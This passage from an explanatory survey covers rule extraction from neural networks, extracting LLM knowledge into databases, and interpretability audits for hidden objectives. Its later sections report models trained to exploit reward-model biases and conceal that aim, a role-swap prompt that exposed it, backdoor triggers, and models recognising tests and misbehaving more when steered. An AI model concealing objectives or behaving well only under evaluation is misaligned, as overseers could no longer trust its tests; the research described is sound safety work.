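On the promoter data, Trepan's tree agreed with the correct answers (87.6%) more often than with the network (85.7%). The tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of the sequences, and exactly one of them was right each time. Since the network's accuracy was 3 points higher, only the network must have been right on about 8.7% of all sequences, and only the tree on about 5.6%. The network was wrong on 9.4% of all sequences, so the tree corrected about 60% of the network's mistakes but also made new ones.

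These corrections would improve a knowledge base, but an engineer who read the tree to find the network's mistakes would miss more than half of them.

Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. When a network gets a case wrong on a yes/no task, extracted rules that give the same answer gain fidelity but lose accuracy, while rules that give the correct answer do the opposite. Rules with 100% fidelity can therefore be no more accurate than the network. Zhou had met this problem with an algorithm that could produce rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy, or the reverse, depending on its settings. The criteria from 1995 required both fidelity and accuracy and gave no way to choose between them.

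Zhou proposes treating these as two different activities. "Rule extraction *using* neural networks" aims to produce accurate, readable rules, and the network is only a tool for getting them. Researchers should judge these rules by accuracy and ignore fidelity. "Rule extraction *for* neural networks" aims to show how a particular network behaves, so fidelity matters and accuracy doesn't, and rules that are more accurate than the network are a bad sign.

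Two of the 1995 reasons for extracting rules therefore require different rules, though they had seemed to require the same ones. Suppose the Pittsburgh network had learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, as Caruana assumed. Rules used to predict where the network will fail must include this one, because it is the most important thing a doctor could learn about the network. Rules for a hospital's expert system must leave it out. A single set of rules could serve both purposes only if someone marked the false ones.

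Zhou considers accurate, readable rules the main goal of the field and understanding the network a secondary one. For anyone concerned with safety, understanding the network comes first. If the goal is accurate rules, using a network makes sense only where networks are more accurate than programs that learn rules directly from the data, as they were in Craven and Shavlik's tests. Even then, extracting rules from a network is NP-hard in many cases, as is learning them from data, which means that nobody knows a method for either that is always fast.

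An extraction program also can't identify which of the network's answers to new inputs are mistakes. When its rules correct one, that is a lucky result of simplification. People who want true rules still have to check them against real cases or ask a specialist, so extraction saves less work than intended.

### Deeper networks

Towell and Shavlik's networks were small by later standards. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents ECLAIRE, a method for networks with several hidden layers. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from the values of that layer's units. For each of these rules, it then learns further rules that predict from the original inputs when that rule's conditions hold. Finally, it pools all the rules about inputs and classifies each new case by a vote among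 them.

Earlier methods worked backwards through the layers and translated every condition separately, so the number of combinations multiplied at each step. On a breast cancer task, an improved version of DeepRED, one of these earlier methods, produced 4,141 rules on average, while ECLAIRE produced 48.

The table gives accuracy, with the average number of rules in brackets:

| Task | Network | Rules extracted by ECLAIRE | Rules learned directly from the data |
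|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task with ten random numbers | 96.6% | 91.8% (87) | 52.6% (1) |
| Subtype of breast cancer from gene activity | 97.9% | 94.1% (48) | 91.1% (18) |
| Particle detection | 86.3% | 84.6% (396) | 81.6% (33) |
| Recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet | 95% | 55.7% (1,219) | 63.1% (469) |

In the artificial task, the answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two numbers is above 0.5, and the other eight numbers are irrelevant. The program that learned directly from the data found nothing, because neither number predicts the answer on its own. The network learned the pattern, and ECLAIRE recovered most of it. This is a good example of a network supplying knowledge that a rule learner missed, although ECLAIRE needed 87 rules to express a pattern that can be stated in one sentence.

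The method failed for letters. The extracted rules lost most of what the network had learned, performed worse than rules learned directly, without the network, and were far too numerous to read. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also tried a version that learned from the original inputs as well as the hidden layers. It reached 64.9%, slightly above the rules learned directly, but it produced 1,842 rules.

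In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie extracted rules from networks that classify medical records. They trained a decision tree to imitate the network, turned the tree into rules, and kept the rules that contributed most to the predictions. On 569 breast tumours, the network was right 94% of the time, the 14 rules taken from the tree 89%, and the best four of those rules 92%. On a diabetes data set, the network was right 77% of the time, the 31 extracted rules 72%, and a selection of eight 73%.

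Four rules with 92% accuracy would suit an expert system well, but Alsowail and colleagues also want to make the network's decisions open to audit. Their selection method doesn't check whether the remaining rules still agree with the network. They chose the four rules by Shapley values, which measure how much each rule contributes on average to the rule set's output. They also tried removing rules according to the change in accuracy, which left 11 rules that were right 92% of the time. By that measure, a rule that copied one of the network's mistakes could count as harmful. They define fidelity but give no figure for it. The network was right for 94% of patients and the four rules for 92% of the same patients, so the two could agree on anywhere from 86% to 98% of them. They also don't compare their rules with rules learned directly from the records, so it is unclear whether the network was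 needed.

### Writing out what a language model knows

A language model can answer questions about millions of people, places and events, so it might be a good source for a knowledge base. Simon Razniewski's group in Dresden has tried to extract the factual knowledge of several models into databases.

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the method. A program prompts the model for all the facts it can give about one starting subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model has to answer in triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Europe, has major city, Munich". The program picks out the names among the objects, prompts the model about each one, and repeats the process. Like Trepan, it questions the model without looking at the weights.

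The group's first large run, with GPT-4o-mini, took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and produced 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects. Some of the results were invented. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024) shows an entry on a cartoonist that is mostly right but includes a made-up spouse. The next database came from GPT-4.1 and cost $14,136. In a manual check of 100 of its 100 million triples, *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) found 75% correct, 14% incorrect and the rest impossible to judge, mostly because they made no sense.

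Names caused many problems. Munich is both a city and a film, and a program that treats them as one subject will mix up their facts. Other subjects have several names and end up with several entries. To address this, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, gave each subject an identifier and a short description. A model compares each name with the most similar existing entries and either matches it to one of them or treats it as a new subject.

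When the program told subjects apart only by name, the database had 365 members of the eurozone. When it used identifiers, the database had 30. The real number is 21, and the database still had too many because it did not always separate countries from their governments. So a database can give a wrong answer to a basic question even when most of its triples are true.

The new database used GPT-5.1 for the facts. It took 70 days, cost $6,992 and contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects. People checked 200 triples against the web, and an AI system with web search checked 1,000. In a shorter account of the same database, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, add what happened when the AI system didn't see the description of the subject:

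| Who checked | True | Plausible but unconfirmed | Implausible | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| AI system | 92.8% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| AI system without descriptions | 80.0% | 10.3% | 2.0% | 7.7% |

Much of the rise from 75% to 94.5% probably comes from the descriptions, which make clear who or what a triple is about. The rise therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 is that much more reliable than GPT-4.1.

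Even a 2% error rate would mean about 770,000 false triples in a database this size. Since the figure rests on only four false triples out of 200, the true number could easily be anywhere from 200,000 to 1.9 million. The database has no references to help a user find the false ones. Hu and colleagues say it should be viewed as an approximation of what the model believes, not as a "gold-standard" knowledge base.

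### Inspecting the model or using its facts

In Zhou's terms, this is extraction *for* a network. The group's latest tool, *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), has the same aim and lets anyone build such a database from a model and a topic of their choice. It keeps false statements that an encyclopedia should delete, because it is meant for inspecting models. In one example, the model GPT-6-Luna placed the two wings of the Transamerica Pyramid, a skyscraper in San Francisco, near its base, although they are near the top.

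Inspecting a model's knowledge this way can show things that a fixed set of test questions would miss. The database from GPT-5.1 contains about 70,000 men and 34,000 women, and about 86,000 entries linked to the United States compared with 1,000 linked to China. A single query returns these counts, and nobody has to suspect a particular gap beforehand.

It is less certain how well such a database represents the model, because the answers depend on how the program asks. When Giordano and colleagues asked one model about San Francisco, it produced 63,900 facts in Spanish and 51,200 in English. They describe the result as a lower bound on the knowledge in a model. The checks on the database measure accuracy, meaning whether its triples are true. Measuring fidelity would require testing whether the model gives the same answer when asked about the same fact in another way.

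Some people will still want to use the facts themselves. In a sample of 1,000 subjects from the GPT-5.1 database, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, a large knowledge base that volunteers maintain. Checkers could confirm about 90% of the missing subjects, so most appear to be real. A curator could use them as suggestions for new entries.

The need that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle described in 1995 has therefore changed but not disappeared. Programs still use databases of facts, because a database can count and sort its entries, and people can correct it one entry at a time. But someone who wants a single fact can now ask a language model without extracting anything. Collecting facts has also become cheap. The 38.4 million triples cost $6,992, or about a fiftieth of a cent each. Checking them is now the slow part, since at one minute per triple it would take one person about 320 years of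 full-time work.

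## Searching a language model for a hidden objective

Razniewski's group questioned language models to extract their knowledge. Safety researchers also want to find a model's objective, and asking the model may not produce an honest answer. They use "objective" to mean a result that a model's choices tend to bring about in many situations, including new ones. A model could acquire an objective that its developers never intended and would reject if they knew about it. The need to find such objectives is a newer version of the 1995 safety reason for explaining a trained network, and developers now look for them before they release a model.

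### Why developers look inside

Tests only sample a model's behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has a 1% chance of seeing it. If all 10,000 go well, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that handles 10 million conversations a day could then still fail up to 3,000 times daily.

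Running more tests lowers this limit, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A language model may recognise a test, for example because the story is too neat or the company described doesn't exist. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, it will get a perfect score no matter how many tests there are.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of mechanistic interpretability, argues that safety training and adversarial testing, which work on behaviour, are not robust to "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while having others. Evidence from the model's internal computation might reveal whether it really shares those aims.

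An easier alternative is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This has worked well, but it is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey's team at Anthropic gives this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal values directly.

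### A model trained to hide something

To test whether a search for a hidden objective can succeed, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), then asked other researchers to investigate it without telling them its objective.

The objective concerned reward models. A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training, in place of human raters. It makes mistakes, so some answers score better than they deserve. Marks and colleagues wanted a model that gives whatever answers it believes reward models favour, even when these are worse for the user. They trained it in stages:

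1. **Knowledge.** They trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, and Python code that names things in a style most Python programmers avoid.
2. **Behaviour.** They trained it to exploit most of these biases, but left out a few.
3. **Concealment.** They trained it not to reveal the objective when someone asked about it.

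The model also exploited the biases left out of the second stage, which is good evidence that it had learned the general objective. If it had learned only separate habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, there would be no reason to expect it to exploit biases that its training text had only described.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read the replies, did not find it.

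The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attacks on the model's behaviour. One attack that works on this model is having it write the user's side of a conversation. The model had learned to conceal the objective when speaking as the assistant, but it could reveal it when writing as somebody else. This attack doesn't require the weights or the training data, but it needs an interface that lets people control which side the model writes.

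### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number often seems to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Goodfire used in the Alzheimer's study, tries to rewrite this list as a sum of a few recognisable features. Its first half calculates how strongly each feature is present, and its second half rebuilds the list by multiplying each feature's strength by that feature's own fixed direction and adding up the results. There are usually far more features than numbers in the list, and training keeps most of them at zero for any given word by minimising

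(error in the rebuilt list)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets how heavily to penalise active features. Suppose a layer produces only two numbers, both equal to 3, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder could rebuild the list from the first two features at strength 3 each, with a penalty of 6λ, or from the third alone at strength 4.24, with a penalty of 4.24λ. It learns to use the third. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by reading the passages of text in which it is strongest, or by having another language model read them.

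In an audit, a researcher might check which features are active when the model adds chocolate to a vegetable soup. If one of these features is also strongly active on documents about the biases of reward models, the researcher has a good lead. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) counts extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders.

The features need careful checking because an autoencoder never rebuilds the list exactly and can produce plausible features even from a network with random weights. In the auditing experiment, checking was easy because the teams could read the training documents.

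### Internal analysis or the training data?

The experiment can't show how much of the success came from looking inside the model. Three teams had both the weights and the data, and the fourth had neither. To separate their effects, the researchers would have had to give one team only the weights and another only the data.

The training data may have mattered a great deal. The invented documents described the biases openly, so a team that searched for "reward model" could have found the biases without analyzing the network. Even the autoencoder method depends partly on the data if the passages that explain a feature come from the training documents. In that case, the autoencoder works as an index that points to the right documents before anyone has thought of the right search term. This is useful in a large collection, but it differs from inferring an objective from the weights.

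Marks and colleagues also tried eight auditing techniques themselves, already knowing the hidden objective. Such a trial can show that a technique produces signs of the objective, but not that an auditor who did not already know it would recognise them. In experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, attribution maps were much better at confirming a known shortcut than at revealing an unknown one. The blind part of the auditing experiment is therefore the stronger evidence.

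A real hidden objective would probably be harder to find. It might develop because training accidentally rewarded it, in which case no document would describe it. The training data would also be much larger. But the developer could examine which answers training had rewarded, and would have months to search instead of three days.

More recent work relies less on the training data. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that researchers had deliberately given hidden behaviours, such as a "backdoor" that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain trigger. They compared each neuron (a single hidden unit) in the altered model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the weights.

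This method requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared. Developers keep such copies, but an outside auditor may not get one. The method should work best when someone has added one behaviour in a short period of extra training. If an objective developed slowly during the main training, the earlier copy would differ from the later one in many other ways.

The fourth team's failure is perhaps the most important result for an outside auditor. Companies usually let the public send messages to their best models but keep the weights and training data private. The experiment suggests that an auditor with only public access could miss an objective that the developer's staff would find. However, one team is very little evidence, and another team might have thought of the attack in which the model writes the user's words.

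### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Developers publish a report called a system card when they release a model, and Anthropic's cards have included evidence from inside the model since 2025. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. According to Google DeepMind, its rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% on some of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model was also much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, so the score could have meant either that it was well behaved in general or that it behaved well only when it recognised a test.

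Anthropic compared the model's features at different points in training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" and for "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training. They were also active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. This suggested that the model represented the emails as artificial, but not that it behaved well for that reason.

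So the researchers intervened. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the method. They recorded the model's internal values for a prompt such as "you're in a test" and for one such as "you are talking to a real user". The difference between the two lists is a vector that roughly represents being tested:

v = values for the test prompt − values for the real-use prompt

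While the model worked through the alignment tests, the researchers subtracted a multiple of v from its internal values. This technique, called steering, leaves the weights unchanged. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes its effects on "honeypots" (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and on longer conversations with an auditor. The model mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Google DeepMind puts the rate of misalignment with steering at roughly 8%.

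The 0% rate was therefore too low, and repeating the same tests could not have revealed this. But 8% isn't necessarily the rate in real use. Subtracting a vector can disturb a model in other ways, which may cause misbehavior unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind describes this as a core difficulty. One check is to subtract random vectors of the same size. If they raise the rate just as much, the increase isn't evidence about test awareness. Steering may also have removed only part of the awareness, which would make 8% too low.

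Anthropic still released the model. The internal evidence changed how much anyone should trust the test results, which matters to a company deciding on a release.

It would have been hard to get the same evidence with less effort. The developer could write more realistic tests, but Google DeepMind considers it very difficult to make them realistic enough, at least in the long term. Telling the model that a scenario is real might only make it more suspicious. The method was very simple, requiring one pair of prompts and no detailed account of how the model recognises a test. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of research on them.

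### Later system cards

Anthropic continued to use these methods on its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, which sometimes left concerning information about Anthropic out of its answers. To investigate, Anthropic monitored the model's features and sampled text it wrote as someone other than the assistant, a technique much like the attack on the model with the hidden objective. The system card that describes this work also has a section on the model's "internal conflation of roleplay with deception". If a model represents playing a role and deceiving someone in similar ways, a feature labelled "deception" can be active when the model isn't deceiving anyone.

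The same uncertainty affects the April 2026 findings on Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that part of the card, says that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4a*, a companion summary, features for rule-breaking and concealment were regularly active when the model did something forbidden, even if its written reasoning gave no hint of this. This activity doesn't settle whether the model intended to conceal anything, because a feature for concealment might also activate when the model recognises that its action looks like concealment.

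Before letting its own staff use the model in tools that can act on a computer, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests, and interpretability researchers took part. The tests found no coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic also decided not to make the model generally available, which it attributes to the model's large increase in capabilities rather than to the alarming features.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour had been modest so far, and the company decided to keep watching the trend.

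The trend had continued by November. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs of test awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that internal evidence linked the awareness to a specific choice the audited model made. 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

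This figure does not show how the choices changed. In some of those transcripts the model might have refused a harmful request because it suspected a test, and in others it might have taken a risk because it thought nothing was real. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the system card estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect. The complaint is reasonable, since the Sonnet 4.5 experiment had already shown how to get a rough estimate. Without one, a reader knows that the test results are less reliable but not how much to correct them.

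### Does understanding make a model safer?

Barez and colleagues conclude that understanding AI can provide useful tools for safety but is not a solution on its own, according to the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*. They propose judging an explanation by how accurately it identifies the processes behind a behaviour (its faithfulness), how completely it explains them, whether the findings are consistent, whether tests can verify them, and how easily people can understand them. The 1995 criteria for extracted rules already included consistency and comprehensibility, but not faithfulness.

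Barez and colleagues also list false confidence as a risk. A developer who has found plausible features for honesty might test the model less, and would then be worse off than one who knew nothing about its internals.

Orgad and colleagues define an explanation as useful if it leads someone to make a decision outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They list Anthropic's use of internal evidence in a safety audit among the successes. It is a limited success by this definition, because the system cards show that the evidence changed how Anthropic interpreted its tests, but not that it stopped or delayed a release.

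Orgad and colleagues also note that interpretability has to compete with simpler methods. On a benchmark called AxBench, prompting a model or training it further often steered it better than methods that act on its internal activations. This result weakens the case for using interpretability to control models. It matters less for an audit, which aims to find out what a model does when nobody has corrected it. Orgad and colleagues still argue that developers can't fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what the model is optimising for.

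Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had reached a similar view of the simpler methods by the end of 2025. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks but gave this up for narrower aims. It lists several obstacles. The errors of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers switch off one part of a model to see what it does, other parts compensate, which hides the effect. Modern models also work in long sequences of steps and use outside tools, which makes the process far more complicated than predicting one word.

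The team now chooses a task with a measurable result, such as finding a model's hidden goal, and tries the simplest methods first. Nanda says sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody expected, but simpler methods beat them when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. An audit for an unknown objective is a search for unexpected explanations, at least until someone suspects a particular objective.

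*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post on yogesh.bearblog.dev, argues that this compromise is unstable and that researchers should "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". Google DeepMind admits part of the problem, which is that a lie detector that only notices when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could do perfectly on a test and fail on a more subtle liar. But giving up measurable tasks doesn't solve this problem. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders rebuilt a model's internal values, and says this taught it little about whether the autoencoders were useful.

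Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Its long-term aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team was now focusing on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as investigating why Claude models had attacked real computer systems.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

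The narrower aims leave a gap in the safety argument. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's view that interpretability could "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". Convincing evidence of one hidden objective is enough to show that a model is unsafe, but showing that it has none requires an account of everything that could produce one. Researchers who understand only part of the model can't tell whether a hidden objective lies in the rest. Proving a property of a collision-avoidance network was difficult for a similar reason, but the engineers could at least write that property down.

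The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is trying to close this gap by calculation. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the plan. Researchers would follow a model's training, record the structure that develops in the model, and use that structure to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically. They would then train the model to lower the estimate. The method is meant to work even if no test has produced a catastrophic failure.

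Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains the idea with an output that depends on three independent conditions. Suppose that a model fails only if all three hold, and that each holds for one input in a thousand. Failures then occur once in a billion inputs:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

A tester who knows nothing about the structure would need about 3 billion inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Someone who knows it can estimate the probability of each condition separately from perhaps 100,000 inputs and multiply the results. This works only if the conditions are independent, so a mistake about the structure could make the estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

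The Alignment Research Center's plan does not require people to understand the structure, because a program could use a description far too long for anyone to read. This would answer the safety question without producing an explanation in the 1995 sense, and it would be closer to verification. The plan is still mostly a research programme, and Winer calls it a "hoped-for pipeline".

### Ninety per cent or less than a hundredth of one per cent

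In October 2026, researchers publicly disputed how far they are from a full understanding. They had developed sparse autoencoders largely because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea known as superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that this was mostly a misreading and that researchers can study the neurons directly. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that they share.

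Cammarata works at Goodfire and bases the argument partly on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and the audits count each sign separately, as a "pole". They found that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

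Part of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, and part may come from how a job is defined. One neuron responds to the Titanic, but more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone could count these as one job or as several. Cammarata says the percentage depends on such choices and is only a rough guide.

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles whose role people can describe, while Hilton's is a share of a model's inner workings as a whole. The summary in *Media Monitor* gives no unit for Hilton's figure, which is best read as a judgement that almost everything remains unexplained rather than as a count.

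The two figures could both be roughly right, because knowing what makes a neuron fire is different from knowing how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Suppose an answer depends on 100 neurons and researchers have a 90% chance of describing each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance that they have described all 100 correctly is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Hilton did not arrive at the figure this way, and an explanation might still hold despite a few mistakes about minor neurons. But a high success rate on individual neurons can still mean a low one on the whole answer. Describing neurons also leaves out attention, the part of a language model that carries information from one word to another.

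The number of neurons involved in real models is much larger than 100. A technical paper by Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire kept only the most active 8% or so of certain neurons for each token (a word or part of a word), switched off the rest, and found that the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them:

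| Model family | Sizes compared (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These are the neurons needed to preserve the model's predictions in general, and a specific behaviour may depend on far fewer. Even so, a person reading one neuron description per second would need more than three days to read the descriptions for a single token in the largest Gemma model. A complete explanation would therefore require grouping neurons into larger parts or having other AI systems read the descriptions.

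Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far, and accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Money is also at stake. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it.

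Readable neurons would be valuable to an auditor even if Hilton is right about the network as a whole. The auditor could study them without first training a sparse autoencoder, a second network with errors of its own. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for has no labelled examples, so neurons may be the better place to start a search for a hidden objective.

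## Plausible explanations of random networks

An auditor who reads a description of a model's neurons, or a doctor who looks at a heat map, assumes that the explanation depends on what the network has learned. Researchers can test this by replacing the learned weights with random numbers. The network then gives useless answers, so the explanation should change too, but with several popular methods it changes surprisingly little.

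### Attribution maps before and after

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on image networks, including Inception v3, which recognises objects in photographs. They made attribution maps for a picture of a small bird, randomised the layers nearest the output, and made the maps again. They worked back through the network in 17 stages until no learned weights were left.

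| Method | How it scores a pixel | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the output changes as the pixel gets brighter | Clear change |
| Grad-CAM | Which areas of the last convolutional layer favour the answer | Clear change |
| Integrated gradients | Average gradient between a blank image and the real one, times the pixel's value | Bird still visible, but signs scrambled |
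| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, discarding negative values on the way back | Almost none |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times guided backpropagation | Almost none |

The sign of an attribution shows whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. With integrated gradients, the signs became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the attribution map still looked right. This happens because the method multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's value. In an image of a white numeral on a black background, every black pixel has the value 0 and scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the numeral shows up in the map of any network.

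The guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. People may find such a map convincing because it outlines the object they themselves would have looked at. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that fails the test can't help debug a network.

Expected Gradients, the method used in the COVID-19 study, also multiplies gradients by a difference in pixel values, so it may share this weakness. The study's experiment with swapped side markers is therefore better evidence than its maps.

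### Is the test fair?

A method can fail the test even when its maps depend on the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that the test photographs usually show one centred object. A correct map of the trained network highlights that object, and a correct map of a random network may do the same, because even random layers can respond more to an object than to a plain background.

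They therefore paired pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object in each pair that was on a list, in this case the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both pictures for a random one. The method passed the test when the correct map was something other than "the object in the picture".

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the measure because the test rewards maps that change, and pure noise changes most. Randomising the top layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. The type of random numbers may matter too, according to *Investigating sanity checks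 for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

Binder and colleagues prefer to change the image. They blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that revealed the tag on the horse photographs, did better on this test than gradients or integrated gradients. (Lapuschkin, who led the horse study, is one of the paper's authors.)

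These replies show that guided backpropagation doesn't ignore the weights altogether. But if trained and random networks produce similar maps for ordinary photographs, someone judging a map by eye still can't tell whether the network has learned anything.

### Features from an untrained language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few features. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on five versions of each model:

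- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with random weights of about the same size as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained model's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input
- as a control, the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of every token's embedding, so that a word looked different each time it appeared

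Another language model did the scoring. It read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those words. The score is an AUC, so guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores, while the control scored close to 0.5. The random versions did worse than the trained ones for the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

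The control suggests that explanations of random networks can seem plausible because a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn an easily described feature for that word. In the untrained model, one feature responded to "trainers" and another to "papers". These features are real, but they reflect the input text rather than anything the network learned.

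Some of the descriptions were also vague. One feature of a random network responded to the letters "lat", as in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname Dovlatov. Its description began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts", which fits almost any text.

The trained and random models did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, and some of these features still matched their descriptions well. Features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers conclude that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, though they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models. They recommend routine comparisons with random networks.

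An auditor searching for hidden objectives learns from a feature that responds only to the words "reward model" just that the text mentions reward models, which anyone could see by reading it.

### Random parts in the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version they fixed every feature's direction at random. In another they fixed at random the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature. In a third, the directions could move, but only within a limited distance of a random starting point. These versions came close to ordinary autoencoders on four common measures:

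| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in the layer's values that it reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact in the model without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

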